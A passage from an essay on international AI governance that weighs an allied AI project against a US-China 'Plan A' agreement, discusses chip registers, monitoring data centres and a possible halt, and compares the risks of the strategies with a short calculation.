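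Zvi would welcome Buterin's deal but asks who would make it and why anyone should expect the parties to honour it. People have already rushed past many supposed red lines in AI. One partial remedy is to make stopping the default. If chips needed a regular code from the rival country to keep running, as Kokotajlo proposes for Plan A, either government could halt the other's work by withholding its code once a trigger was met. Leaders might refuse to give a rival that power, but an unenforced promise would do little to restrain either side in a race.

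### Letting rivals join later

An allied project could start without China and admit it later, as Forethought's design allows. A small group can start sooner, and by the time it invites China, it might have a working laboratory, a security system and benefits to offer.

The terms of entry are the main obstacle. Under Forethought's voting rules, the shares left for China to buy would be too few to block anything the founders agreed on. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to pace AI that keeps it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. Threats may persuade Beijing to negotiate, but they also give it a reason to build its own chips faster, and they don't make second place more acceptable.

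A critic whom Zvi discusses thinks China might accept equality with the United States but not American superiority. Zvi replies that even a wise and cooperative American government might be unable to offer equality without getting a lot in return. If both are right, there may currently be no deal that both countries would accept. Zvi adds that many deals looked impossible for this reason before they were signed.

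Waiting also makes it harder to admit China, which has the most to offer while it can still race. Once the allied project is far ahead, its members have less reason to share control. China can foresee this, so it may keep racing instead of waiting for an invitation. The founders could reduce this problem by publishing the conditions for entry, including voting rights, before the project starts.

Plan A works in the opposite order. Rodriguez and Cox explain that it would begin with the United States and China and eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain. Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others would check that it did. Plan A is harder to start than an allied project, but it deals with the most dangerous rivalry first.

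### Moving from Plan A to a halt

Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but he can imagine it producing evidence that convinces leaders to shut AI development down. He thinks a shutdown would have a chance of succeeding. From the other side of the debate, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* similarly argues that building somewhat better AI under an agreement could provide clearer evidence of misalignment and help countries move to a more stable halt, even if nobody can ever align superintelligence.

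For this to work, the evidence has to arrive before AI becomes too dangerous to study, and leaders have to act on it while AI is making their countries richer. Soares thinks humanity would have to be especially competent and lucky. But the inspections and chip records that Plan A needs would also make a halt easier to enforce if governments later chose one.

### What governments can't improvise

Political will can appear suddenly. In early 2020 few people expected governments to close most businesses and hand out trillions in cash, but within months many did. Zvi argues that more planning in January and February would have been extremely valuable, even though most people would have dismissed it. Astral Codex Ten makes the same case for publishing Plan A, citing the economist Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in crises and favours whoever has a plausible plan ready.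 Leicht also wants measures ready for a crisis, so people who disagree about treaties can still agree on preparing for one.

Diplomats can draft an agreement quickly, as they did after Chernobyl, but the devices for monitoring data centres are one to two years away, even on an optimistic estimate. Governments also need trained inspectors, laws that allow foreigners into private buildings and an emergency plan that specifies who can order a halt.

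Records are the hardest to replace later, because chips change hands. The world's stock of chips is growing so fast that a complete register of new chips begun today would cover most of the stock within a year. If governments waited, they would have to search for those chips. Triggers also need early measurements, because nobody can identify an unusual jump in how much research AI does alone without knowing the earlier figures.

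### Whether preparing for both weakens each

The objection to combining the strategies is that a government may do both badly. China may see American talk of verification as a way to slow China down while the United States races ahead. American companies may see it as a sign that Washington will soon stop them, and rush to finish first. An off switch could also make leaders complacent, because they could promise to use it later.

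Some preparations help both strategies, while others help one at the other's expense:

| Preparation | Effect on national development | Effect on a later agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Registering chips | Exposes smuggling | Gives inspectors a starting count |
| Protecting model weights | Preserves the lead | Makes secret projects slower |
| Monitoring domestic data centres | Helps regulators supervise companies | Tests the equipment |
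| Building data centres as fast as possible | May extend the lead | Makes a collapse more dangerous |
| Moving research to classified military sites | Protects secrets | Puts the research where inspectors can't go |

The first three make sense under either strategy, so a government can start on them now even if it is unsure about the four estimates. They take money and expert time, though, and can reveal weaknesses to a rival. The last two require the government to choose between the strategies.

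The value of preparing for an agreement also depends on how likely it is to be signed. In the break-even example, an agreement with an even chance of holding has a risk of 22.5%, compared with 30% under national development. Suppose the preparations give it a 10% chance of being signed. If they don't slow the national project, they lower the overall risk by 0.75 percentage points. But if they slow it enough to raise its risk from 30% to 31% when no agreement follows, the overall risk is about 30.2%, slightly worse than not trying. With a 20% chance of signing, the same preparations lower the overall risk to 29.3%. Someone convinced that China will never sign therefore has a reason to oppose preparations that slow the project, such as keeping military research open to inspection, but little reason to oppose a chip register that also catches smugglers.
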